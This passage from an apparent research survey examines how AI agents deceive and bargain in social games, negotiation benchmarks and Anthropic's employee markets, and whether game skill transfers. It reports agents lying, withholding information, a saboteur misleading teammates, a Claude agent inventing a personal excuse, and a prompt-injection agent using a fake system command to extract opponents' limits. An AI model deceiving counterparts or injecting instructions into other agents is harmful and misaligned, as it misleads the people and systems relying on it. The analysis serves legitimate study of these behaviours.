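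The competitive agents look more strategic. They planned deception about five times as often as the aligned agents, and nearly always carried it out by keeping quiet. Silence fits their goal, since an agent that wants to keep the food it finds doesn't need to lie if it can say nothing. A monitor that reads only messages would miss this kind of deception.

Such silence is deceptive if the others assume that a silent agent has found nothing, but if they know that everyone is competing, it is closer to a buyer's refusal to reveal a reservation price. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) classifies withholding information in negotiation as strategic deception, although negotiators do this routinely and usually regard it as legitimate.

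The judgement that a deception was planned also depends on a language model's reading of the agent's private plan, which may not describe how the agent reached its decision. The experiment used only one model, which did little reasoning before each answer.

### Why the counts vary so much

How deception is defined can greatly change its measured rate. Casey and colleagues' figure of 73% includes staying silent and suggesting that another agent take the death room. Counting only false statements about the rooms or about what the agent knew would have reduced the figure to one game in 392. Opus 5 and Fable 5 usually proposed the death room to someone else, which is seriously misleading but doesn't require a false statement.

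*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) studied the party game Mafia and counted everything a mafia player said as a lie, even if it was true. In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), which uses the similar game Werewolf, models judged whether their own statements were deceptive. Ordinary villagers, who have nothing to hide, called 107 of their 150 statements deceptive, often because they had been cautious or left something out.

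The number of opportunities matters as well. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) points out that a game with no strategic opportunities can't produce strategic lies, and therefore measures

lies told when a lie would help / situations in which a lie would help

Suppose one agent lies in 10 of 100 rounds and another lies in 20. Lying would help the first agent in 20 rounds and the second in 80. If both lie only when it helps, the first lies in half of the rounds where it could gain and the second in a quarter, even though the second lies twice as often overall.

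Shi also reports a deception rate per round in the settlement games of 23.25% for aligned agents and 7.95% for competitive ones, and calls this a rate per opportunity. But an agent can have a chance to speak without having a chance to gain by deceiving, and aligned agents had very little to gain.

A single model can look honest or dishonest depending on the game. Shi and colleagues compared models' plans, announcements and actions in repeated games. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in one game but broke it 61.9% of the time in another, and GPT-5.2's rates ranged from 15.3% to 96.7%. A company therefore can't use an average over unrelated games to predict how often its purchasing agent will mislead suppliers.

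### Are models better at deceiving than at detecting deception?

Several researchers have concluded that language models deceive better than they detect deception. Much of the evidence comes from Among Us, a game in which a few impostors secretly kill the crewmates. The crewmates try to complete a set of tasks, and vote to eject anyone they suspect.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 text-based games with 18 models from 2025 or earlier. They gave each model one rating as an impostor and another as a crewmate, using the Elo system from chess. The predicted chance that an impostor wins is

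1 / (1 + 10^((average crewmate rating − impostor rating) / 400))

so an impostor rated 200 points above the crewmates should win about 76% of the time. Models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were much better impostors than the other models but about equally good crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso infer that progress in AI has improved deception more than detection.

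The structure of the game could explain some of this gap. Each game had two impostors and five crewmates, with models assigned at random. A strong model therefore made up half of the impostor team but only a fifth of the crew, where four weaker players could outvote it. Even if it were equally good at both roles, its skill would probably be less clear from its results as a crewmate.

*Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem in a 3D version of the game by having one model play both impostors and one model play all six crewmates. Over 1,152 games among 12 models, win rates in the two roles had a correlation of 0.71, so good impostors were usually good crewmates too. But crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks. In a related experiment with two of the models, 98 of the crewmates' 105 wins came this way and only seven came from voting out the impostors. The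 correlation may therefore largely reflect general competence at the game.

Models do less well when tested directly on detecting deception. In Agarwal and colleagues' Werewolf games, players were right 52% of the time when judging whether others' statements were deceptive. They were slightly more suspicious of the Seer and the Doctor, who are on the villagers' side, than of the werewolves. These figures are rough, because the paper gives the number of statements as 7,320 in one place and 324 in another. The werewolves won 70 of 100 games, but that partly depends on how many werewolves the rules allow, so it doesn't by itself show that the models are better at deceiving than at detecting deception.

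Kao and colleagues gave a language model transcripts of Mafia games, some played by GPT-4o and some by people, and asked it to name the two mafia players. It found at least one in 52% of the GPT-4o games and 59% of the human games. Guessing would have succeeded in 38% and 40% of them respectively, so GPT-4o's advantage over people was small. The GPT-4o players also wrote about 110 words per message, compared with six for the humans, so it is hard to tell whether the gap came from better lying or from differences in the text the detector read.

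Detecting deception well also means believing those who tell the truth. In *Four Bridges*, agents entered the death room 44% of the time when they questioned an honest warning, compared with 21% when they didn't. Similarly, a buyer who dismisses every mention of a rival will sometimes lose a machine they wanted.

There is decent evidence that models from 2025 were poor at detecting lies, but the evidence that models are worse at detecting deception than at deceiving is weaker. Newer models may have improved, as Claude Mythos 5's results with Anthropic's lying scout suggest.

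### Is manipulation a sign of skill?

Crude manipulation can work on a weak opponent. Shi describes a game in which five diners each order a cheap or an expensive meal and split the bill equally. Each diner gains by ordering the expensive meal whatever the others do, but they are all better off if everyone orders the cheap one. Before ordering, they announce their choices. When one Llama 4 Maverick agent played with four copies of Claude Opus 4.6, it averaged 0.02 points a round and the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The Claude agents announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones, and Llama kept behaving as if it believed them.

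The same trick achieved nothing against a better opponent. When one Claude agent joined four copies of GPT-5.2, everyone ordered the expensive meal and earned 2.00, and within a few rounds they stopped lying about it. Claude's large gain against Llama is therefore stronger evidence of Llama's weakness than of Claude's skill at manipulation.

Deceiving more often doesn't reliably help either. Milkowski and Weninger (2026) analysed 1,100 games of Among Us between copies of Llama 3.2 in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*. They classed 91.2% of deceptive remarks as equivocation, meaning vague or evasive language, and only 2.2% as false statements. None of the types of deception they measured predicted who won. They labelled remarks by honest crewmates as well as impostors, so some of the equivocation may not have been meant to deceive.

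In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competed to win bids. One group of models deceived more when explicitly permitted to, but their win rate was 66%, compared with 80% when the instructions didn't mention deception. Similarly, when Olson and colleagues altered open models to make them less likely to refuse requests, the models generally defected more often but were worse at achieving their goals.

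Some deception takes skill. Ahn and colleagues found that their three best impostor models pretended to do crewmates' tasks 6.6 times as often as the three worst. To do this well, an impostor has to know what innocent behaviour looks like to the other players. But Kimi K2.5, which was among the best impostors, relied more on false claims in meetings. The researchers also acknowledge that some of what they labelled deception may simply be competent play.

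An honest agent may be more capable than a deceptive one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest skill rating in LieCraft while choosing deception least often, and its success as a defector suggests that it could deceive well when it chose to. In *Four Bridges*, the informed agent got a food room to itself in 91% of games. Its success rate differed little between honest and deceptive behaviour, and most of its deception was unnecessary.

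Honesty can still worsen an agent's results. Casey and colleagues also adjusted a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, to make it more honest. The strongest adjustment eliminated its deception, but it then got a food room to itself in only 27% of games, down from 80%. This was partly because the other agents responded faster and could act on its warnings before it had secured a room. Judged by its score alone, the model would have seemed much less capable, but the researchers found no clear sign that it had become worse at playing.

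## How AI agents bargain in business cases and with real goods

Bargaining skill is easier to measure in business negotiations than in Diplomacy or Among Us. The parties talk without also having to move armies or find impostors, and each party's result is the deal it gets compared with what it would have had by walking away. But nearly all the negotiations in these studies have only two parties, so they can't test alliances.

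### Business-school cases

In each business-school case in PieArena, which Zhu and colleagues released in February 2026, two parties get private instructions. They exchange messages for up to six rounds and then submit the terms of a contract, which a program converts into points. If they don't agree, each gets the value of its best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA).

Some of the cases are only about price, while others, such as job offers, involve several issues. One case is a licence with payments that depend on a later approval. Both parties can expect to gain from such payments when they disagree about how likely approval is. Suppose the licence's owner thinks approval is 80% likely and the buyer thinks it is 20% likely. A promise to pay 100 on approval is worth 80 to the owner, but the buyer expects it to cost only 20. If the buyer makes the promise in return for a discount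 of 50 today, each expects to come out 30 ahead. To spot this trade, an agent has to find out what the other party believes as well as what it wants.

The researchers collected 167 sessions with MBA students who were finishing a negotiation course, and more than 25,000 negotiations between models. In 23 of the human sessions, two students negotiated a job offer with each other. The researchers compared the joint gains of these pairs with those of 13 models, each playing against a copy of itself. These are some of the results, on a normalised scale:

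| Negotiators | Without scaffold | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of students | 0.874 | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

Without the scaffold, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better than the students, while Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly worse. With the scaffold, no model did significantly worse than the students. It made little difference to GPT-5, which had little room to improve, but it raised Grok 3 from slightly below the students to GPT-5's level.

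These scores may slightly overstate the models' ability, because two copies of a model, like copies of Cicero, may understand each other more easily than two students do.

### GPT-5 against business students

GPT-5 was the only model that negotiated with people. In one in-class case, each student sold a property to GPT-5, and price was the only issue. In a balanced sample of 68 deals, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the joint gain. For the used machine with a bargaining zone from 60 to 100, the same share would give the buyer a price of about 76. GPT-5 beat the students both with and without the scaffold, and the difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

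However, the students were always the sellers in the property case. Zhu and colleagues had students negotiate with each other only over the job offer, so there are no results for human buyers. If the property case favours buyers, GPT-5's 60% overstates its skill.

The other case was a negotiation over seven issues in a job offer, and people could play either side. GPT-5 used the scaffold, and the students had just been coached on this kind of negotiation. In a balanced sample of 40 deals, the students took 53.8% of the gain, which isn't significantly different from half. They did the exercise in their own time as a final assignment, so some may have had help. GPT-5 therefore did better than trained students at haggling over a price and about as well as freshly coached students in a more complicated negotiation. Both comparisons leave out the 7–8% of sessions that ended without a deal.

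The sample also limits what we can conclude. The people were students at an elite business school. They probably negotiate better than most consumers, but a company's professional buyers may have years of experience with one kind of contract.

### What separates the better models

The researchers also had different models negotiate with each other. They ranked the models by how they divided the gains, because a 90–10 split is stronger evidence of a difference in skill than a 55–45 split, even though each has one winner. Their statistical model predicts the difference between two shares as

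g(skill of A − skill of B + advantage of speaking first + advantage of the role)

where g is an S-shaped curve. It therefore doesn't credit a model with skill for a good result that came from having the easier role. GPT-5 was clearly the best at price negotiations without the scaffold, and led the cases with several issues when every model had the scaffold.

Some differences between models have little to do with understanding the other party. GPT-5's calculations were right 99.6% of the time and GPT-4.1's only 5.4%. An agent that miscalculates the value of an offer can make a bad deal even if it understands its opponent well. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 failed to respect its BATNA about 5% of the time, which suggests it sometimes accepted a deal when it should have walked away. But arithmetic can't explain all the differences. Grok 3 was among the leaders in the cases with several issues when it had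 the scaffold, even though its calculations without the scaffold were right only 15.3% of the time.

The scaffold could make arithmetic worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in cases with several issues fell from 80.0% to 56.8% with the scaffold. Zhu and colleagues suggest that tracking the other side's preferences and planning each round gave the model too much to handle at once.

Lie rates varied almost as much. The rate was 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 33.9% for GPT-5.2, 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 16.1% for Grok 3 and 11.3% for Grok 4. Many models lied much more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23.3% in cases with several issues to 50.4% in the price-only case, and the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 6.4% to 46.8%. The researchers think this is because negotiators who have only a price to discuss rely on claims the other side can't check, such as a rival quote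 or an urgent deadline.

Models that lied more often than their opponents got a larger share of the gains. This association looks small in practice, although the researchers call it strong. They estimate that a one-unit increase in the gap between two models' lie rates goes with an extra 3.23 percentage points of the gains. If the rates run from 0 to 1, a model that lies 20 percentage points more often than its opponent would get only about 0.6 percentage points more. The association also doesn't prove that lying caused the larger share, because a model that bargains hard may both lie more and refuse more offers.

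PieArena is closer to business than a board game is, but it makes judging a deal's value much easier, because each negotiator receives a list of points for every possible outcome and adds them up. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that real people often struggle to say how much they value each issue, and that some trade-offs, such as money against safety, don't fit a simple sum. The cases are also adapted from well-known teaching material, so the models may have read advice on similar cases.

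### Warm and dominant agents

PieArena mostly compares models, whereas a competition that MIT researchers held online in February 2025 compared prompts for negotiating agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports that 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote the prompts. OpenAI gave the organisers access to its models.

In the final round, every agent negotiated with every other agent twice in each of three cases: the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The whole competition included 180,098 negotiations, all between two parties. The contestants had five days to practise on a lamp sale and a rental contract, but they hadn't seen the chair or job cases, so a prompt that worked for only one set of facts would have done badly.

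The researchers had GPT-4.5 read each prompt and score it from 0 to 100 for warmth, which covers friendliness and an understanding of the other party's needs, and for dominance, which means being forceful about one's own. An agent can be high on both or low on both. The researchers then fitted equations of the form

outcome = a + b × warmth + c × dominance + error

so b estimates how outcomes differ between agents that are equally dominant but not equally warm.

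Warm agents did better overall. They claimed more value in the price negotiations, and earned more points and created more value in the others. But when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at negotiations over several issues that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. They succeeded because they reached more deals. An agent's average result is

chance of a deal × average gain when there is a deal

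Suppose a warm agent closes 90% of its negotiations and gains 18 per deal, while a cold one closes 70% and gains 21. The warm agent averages 16.2 per negotiation and the cold one 14.7, even though the cold agent gains more from each deal.

Part of this difference could come from which negotiations each kind of agent manages to finish, rather than from warm agents being soft. Some opponents are so stubborn that a cold agent reaches no deal with them, while a warm agent reaches a poor one. The poor deal lowers the warm agent's average gain per deal, but the cold agent's average doesn't include its failed negotiation.

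Dominant agents had the opposite strengths. They claimed more value in the price negotiations and got better terms when they made a deal, but dominance didn't help to create value. They also had longer conversations, and long conversations were more likely to end with no agreement.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), which accompanied the final version of the paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, gives examples. An agent called The Art of the Deal had instructions to use "ruthless tactics" and ignore fairness. It struggled to claim value because other agents often walked away. Therapist 2.0 had instructions to build rapport above all, but also to use what it learned from listening to get every bit of value from the deal. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value.

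Therapist 2.0 shows that an agent can be friendly for selfish reasons. False rapport may count as manipulation in the broad sense. But asking what the other party needs can help both sides find a better deal.

The contestants chose how warm to make their agents, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other ways. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, also cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less if one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even when treated badly. If a dealer is the only possible buyer for a machine, a seller who leaves over an insult loses the sale.

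### Winning by tricking the software

NegoMate, the overall winner of the MIT competition, had instructions to prepare carefully for each negotiation by working out its goals, how much each issue mattered and when to walk away. This is standard advice for people too, but NegoMate followed it in all of its nearly 400 negotiations.

Another successful agent, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that another AI system will read. It sent its opponents a message that looked like a system command, asking them to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one, and promising that the answers "will not be visible to me". MIT Sloan reports that the agent did particularly well at claiming value.

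If the seller of the used machine reveals that it would accept 60, the buyer can offer 61 and take 39 of the 40 available. The buyer doesn't have to infer anything from the seller's behaviour or persuade the seller.

An agent that wins this way exploits a security flaw in its opponents, as the fake administrator's command did in Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy test. Such wins are weak evidence of social reasoning because a very simple program could send the same message. In this case, the contestant, not the model, thought of the trick.

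### A market for employees' belongings

In PieArena and the MIT competition, the agents bargained over imaginary goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office had Claude agents trade their belongings in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised and haggled on the company's chat platform without consulting the employees.

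Many agents shared the market and could compete for the same item, but each deal was between two parties. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market at the same time. In two of the four, including the one that determined who got what, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Comparing the two models gave these results:

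| Result | Opus 4.5 compared with Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that an item for sale found a buyer | 7 percentage points higher, which could be luck |

The average price was $20.05 and the median $12, so a difference of two or three dollars is substantial. The gap was larger, at $3.64, when the comparison was limited to items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other. In one case the two models sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer, Opus for $65 and Haiku for $38.

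Opus may have got better prices partly by asking for more, rather than by outwitting the other agent. It asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 because several buyers bid against each other. Haiku asked for $40 and accepted $35. The asking prices account for $20 of the $30 difference. Deciding what a ruby might fetch takes some judgement about other people, but it is a different skill from persuading a buyer to pay more.

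Opus sold to Haiku for an average of $24.18, and to other Opus agents for an average of $18.63. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that Opus typically saved as a buyer. Haiku may have been especially weak against a strong seller, but the two averages may also cover different items, so $2.45 is the safer estimate of Opus's advantage.

### People who didn't notice

The employees rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both parties. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Employees also ranked their results from all four markets, without knowing which model they had in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku one, a split that chance alone would often produce.

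Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off. This seems plausible, because a seller who gets $38 for a broken bike can't know that another agent would have got $65. However, someone may reasonably prefer the agent that got the lower price if it also found them a book they wanted. The rankings cover everything a person bought and sold, so they don't show whether people would notice a bad price if they looked for one. Nobody lost real money by having Haiku, because the employees only exchanged goods according to the deals made in a market where everyone had Opus.

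*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had already described a similar imbalance in simulated sales of consumer products between AI buyers and AI sellers. Some models got much better deals for their users than others did. The agents also made expensive mistakes, such as spending too much or accepting unreasonable deals. An agent can therefore get a better deal because of the other agent's mistakes as well as its own skill. In either case, consumers could get worse deals if their agents are weaker than the ones companies use.

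### Tough instructions and useful instructions

Some employees in Project Deal asked for friendly agents, while others wanted theirs to bargain hard. Sellers with aggressive agents got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic controlled for asking prices, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on the prices sellers got. They also didn't significantly affect the chance of a sale or the prices buyers paid.

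The agents weren't simply ignoring their instructions. One employee asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it stayed in character even while haggling over the folding bike. But the employees chose their own instructions, and an experiment with only 69 people could have missed a modest effect.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) was a more controlled experiment in which employees at six offices each gave away a book and sent an agent to get another one. Many agents were on each trading floor at once and could pitch to anyone. The researchers reran each floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

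The French technology site Clubic reports that 201 employees took part. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless. The other half also had to try to make sure that everyone left with a book, and they agreed twice as often to take a book that ranked lower for their principal. The instructions changed how the agents behaved but had little effect on what they got. Being ruthless added only 0.02 to an agent's average score, while using Opus instead of Haiku added 0.12.

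These results seem to conflict with the MIT competition, in which agents' outcomes varied widely with their instructions. Part of the explanation is that the competition had 180,000 negotiations, which can reveal effects far too small to detect in an office market. The opponents also matter, because ruthless agents in the competition lost deals when others walked away, and agents trading among colleagues may have less reason to walk away.

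The content of the instructions may matter more. Telling an agent to be ruthless gives it an attitude, whereas NegoMate's instructions specified what to work out before making an offer. PieArena's scaffold also gave agents a method, which helped most of the weaker models a great deal but didn't significantly help GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4. If this explanation is right, good instructions will add less as models learn to prepare without them, and the choice of model will matter more. None of these experiments compared an attitude with a method on the same model, so the explanation is still a guess.

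### Knowing what the principal wants

In both of Anthropic's markets, the agents had to learn what the people they represented wanted, whereas PieArena gives agents these preferences as lists of points. In Project Swap, each employee chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and also ranked ten books. The agent's ranking put 61% of pairs of books in the same order as the employee's.

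Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 for guessing. Another way to express this is to subtract the share of pairs it got wrong from the share it got right:

0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22

On this scale, guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. Anthropic calls 61% surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which may be fair, since tastes in books are hard to predict. But an agent at that level could easily bargain skilfully for a book that the person it represents wouldn't have chosen.

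That seems to be what limited the market. Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that results fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. The scores used to compare models have the same weakness because, according to Clubic, they depended on the ranking that Claude had drawn up. The advantage of 0.12 therefore shows that Opus agents were better at getting what Claude thought people wanted, and the employees' own gain may have been smaller.

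In Project Deal, an agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The purchase matched his taste, but the agent had no information about what he owned. He would have caught the mistake at once if the agent had asked him before agreeing to the deal. Better bluffing would have lowered the price but not prevented the mistake.

Another Claude agent, arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, said it had been delayed because it was busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the agent was playing the role of a person online. The day was free, so the agent had little to gain from the story.

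### Several parties and a saboteur

Even in the busiest of these markets, each deal was between two parties, but many business negotiations require several parties to accept the same terms. A property development, for example, may need the agreement of a builder, a city, a union and a group of residents.

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test of this kind. Six agents negotiated over five issues, and each had its own secret scores and a minimum it would accept. A deal needed the support of at least five agents, including two with a veto. GPT-3.5 mostly failed, and GPT-4 did better but still made mistakes. The group succeeded less often when the researchers replaced one of the cooperative agents with a greedy agent or a saboteur.

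A saboteur in such a game can do damage without any skill. Suppose each party independently has a 90% chance of finding a proposal acceptable, and ignore the vetoes. The chance that at least five of the six accept it is

0.9⁶ + 6 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1 ≈ 89%

If one party refuses everything, the other five must all accept, and the chance falls to

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

A drop in agreements doesn't show that a saboteur manipulated anyone. A better test would compare the saboteur with an agent that rejects every proposal and stays silent. If the talking saboteur did more damage, that would be evidence that it influenced the other agents.

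The models in that study are now several generations old. A recent experiment by Anthropic also used a saboteur, although its agents were cooperating rather than bargaining. Dutchcowboys' *Claude speelt zelfstandig online game en leert zelfs zijn teamgenoten te verraden* reports that several Claude agents worked together in the space game EVE Frontier, and that one with secret orders to sabotage the work misled the others.

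The same project also tested trading in a simulated market from the related game EVE Online. Claude Fable 5 returned an average of 43% over nine simulated two-week periods, compared with about 4% for Claude Opus 4.6. But the simulator replayed old orders from the game, so there was nobody to negotiate with. Claude mostly bought cheaply and resold at a small margin, and an agent can be very good at that without being able to persuade anyone to give it a better price.

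In its August 2026 experiments on groups of agents, Anthropic observed that agents work well together when they can treat each other as tools, with clear requests and answers. They have more trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals. None of the experiments with business cases or real goods tested whether agents can agree on terms that suit everyone and then keep working together, as the parties to a joint venture must. Two agents haggling over a bike need only a few messages and may never meet again.

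## Whether skill in games carries over to real negotiation

Transfer means doing better on one task because of skill acquired on another. It is called near transfer when the tasks are similar, such as haggling over a sofa and haggling over a bike, and far transfer when they are dissimilar, such as chess and algebra. Playing Diplomacy or Among Us is very different from negotiating a supply contract, so the premise that skill in games carries over to real negotiation usually depends on far transfer.

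Someone who accepts this premise could mean any of three things, and each needs its own experiment:

| Claim | Experiment that would test it |
|---|---|
| Training on games improves bargaining | Train one copy of a model on a social game and another, for just as long, on puzzles with no other players. Then have both bargain with the same unfamiliar counterparts. |
| Models that rank high in games also rank high in bargaining | Rank many models on both, and compare models of similar general ability. |
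| Tactics that win games also win deals | Tell a random half of the copies of one agent to use a tactic, such as bluffing. Do this in a game and in deals where the other side can leave. |

One claim can be true without the others. For example, models could rank similarly in games and in real negotiations because generally capable models do well at both, even if practising Diplomacy doesn't make a model any better at negotiating contracts.

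### Training models on games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a very simple form of poker, and a negotiation game in which one player's win is the other's loss. The training included no mathematics problems, but the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters, rose from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning.

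The researchers also tried other ways of learning from the same games. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model reached only 39.7%. Copies that played against a fixed opponent improved at first, then levelled off, and training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. This suggests that it mattered to have an opponent that kept improving.

Most of the gain seems to come from general reasoning rather than social skill. GPT-4.1 searched the models' games and mathematics solutions for shared habits of reasoning. Late in training, the models worked through the possible cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. This habit is useful in a negotiation, but it doesn't require reasoning about what someone else believes.

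The models' win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash point the same way. None of them had trained on Truth and Deception, a game about misleading the other player:

| Training | Negotiation game | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.6% | 49.6% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 30.5% | 79.9% |
| Poker | 28.7% | 81.6% |
| Negotiation game | 39.1% | 82.8% |
| All three games | 33.2% | 84.0% |
| Instruction training, no self-play on these games | 46.2% | 75.5% |

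Tic-tac-toe involves no talking or hidden information, but practising it raised the win rate in Truth and Deception by 30.3 points, almost as much as the 33.2 points from practising negotiation. In the negotiation game, practising tic-tac-toe raised the win rate by 14.9 points, compared with 23.5 from practising negotiation. The 8.6-point difference may reflect negotiating skill or just familiarity with the game's rules.

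The base model had not learned to follow instructions, and it won less often at tic-tac-toe than a player making random moves. Much of its improvement may therefore have come from learning to obey the rules and think before answering. The version with ordinary instruction training beat every game-trained copy at negotiation. Models that could already follow instructions also gained less on the reasoning tests, with Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gaining only 2 points.

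Training on hidden-role games can improve skills that are more clearly social. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* found that rewarding a model only for winning was unreliable. In Werewolf, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at about 0.38. Rewarding narrower skills worked better. One small model's accuracy at identifying the secret teams in Avalon rose from about 55% to 78%. When the reward depended on getting the other players to approve or reject a proposed team, its success rate at this rose by 21.3 percentage points.

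But these tests used the same games as the training, and none involved bargaining. Some of what the models learned would probably be useless elsewhere. In Avalon, the Assassin can win at the end by identifying which player is Merlin. A model that always played the Assassin learned to say very little during the game and save its effort for this guess. A buyer who said so little in a negotiation would learn little about what the seller needs.

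Two other projects report wider benefits. *MARSHAL* (2025) trained models on cooperative and competitive two-player games and found that they then worked better in groups of models. It describes the benefit as generalisation to standard reasoning tasks, which is different from getting a better deal. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025) trained agents to persuade in hidden-role games and also reports good results on Sotopia, a set of simulated social tasks that includes negotiations. It says its "training framework" transfers, but that could mean only that the same method works when researchers apply it to new tasks, not that practice in the games improved negotiation.

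### Training models on bargaining

If skill doesn't carry over from one kind of bargaining to another, it is unlikely to carry over from Werewolf. Microsoft researchers tested this in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* by training copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on one task each and testing every copy on six. These are the average scores, from 0 to 1, for some of the combinations:

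| Trained on | Craigslist prices | Marketplace prices | Job offer | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.318 | 0.174 | 0.479 | 0.301 |
| Craigslist prices | 0.583 | 0.491 | 0.447 | 0.266 |
| Marketplace prices | 0.502 | 0.838 | 0.371 | 0.268 |
| Job offer | 0.328 | 0.161 | 0.594 | 0.373 |
| Meeting time | 0.167 | 0.172 | 0.311 | 0.540 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.282 | 0.150 | 0.481 | 0.370 |

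Training on either price task greatly improved the model's score on the other, even though the two had different interfaces and different kinds of opponent. This is clear near transfer. But training on either price task made the model worse at negotiating a job offer, and training on meeting times nearly halved its score on Craigslist prices. Training on dividing books, hats and balls, the most game-like task in the table, helped somewhat with meeting times but made no difference to the job offer and slightly lowered both price scores.

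A likely explanation is that the models learned habits that suit one kind of deal. After training, 78% of buyers' opening offers were below their target price, up from 3%. A low opening offer helps when price is the only issue, but it doesn't help an employer find out that a candidate cares more about holidays than salary.

Skill can also depend on the opponent, but in one study it carried over to unfamiliar buyers. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained Google's Gemma 4 models to sell under contracts with 7 to 10 issues, using two GPT models as buyers. Against two new buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the best training raised the 12-billion-parameter seller's score from 0.525 to 0.601 on a scale from −0.3 to 1. The skill carried over less clearly to unfamiliar goods. In used-car sales, which the training had left out, only two of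 eight gains were clearly above zero, although this test was small.

One of the smallest sellers improved mainly against the GPT buyer. It scored 0.175 higher against GPT-5.6 Terra than against Claude Sonnet 5, while the gap for other sellers of its size was between 0.03 and 0.08. It may have learned what works on one company's models. An agent like this could look skilled in tests against similar models but do worse than its principal expects against a different model or a person.

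*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter buyer trained on bargaining kept a clear lead over Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters. Direct practice evidently works well for improving bargaining agents, but nobody has shown that practice in alliance or hidden-role games is a good substitute.

### Do game rankings predict bargaining rankings?

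The best evidence that success in negotiation games reflects general strategic capability comes from *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a program that invents two-player card games with betting, so models can't have memorised how to play them. Twelve models played 40,412 matches across 50 of these games, and GPT-6 Astra came top. Ten models then played six games of other kinds, including a market and a contract negotiation. In each of the six, the models ranked in much the same order as in the betting games, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.88.

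This is good evidence that results in one kind of game can predict results in a simulated negotiation. But the betting games can't measure persuasion, because players choose from a fixed set of moves and never talk. When the researchers examined the models' reasoning, they found that planning ahead and thinking about hidden cards were associated with better results in games that required them, but thinking about the opponent was not. The betting games probably predict the negotiation because both reward careful planning and calculation.

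*SocialGym* points the other way. It ranked ten models on 18 competitive games, but only two were economic, a token-bargaining game and the card-trading game Bohnanza. Rankings on these two games had a correlation of 0.04 with the overall ranking, which mostly reflects hidden-role games. However, nine of the ten models did so similarly in the economic games that the researchers couldn't tell them apart. With only ten models, a correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.65.

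Different models can struggle in different negotiation games, even when the games are similar. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) found that GPT-4 and Mistral Small had most trouble with one game, while GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B had most trouble with another. Comparisons that rely on a ranking from a single bargaining game are therefore unreliable.

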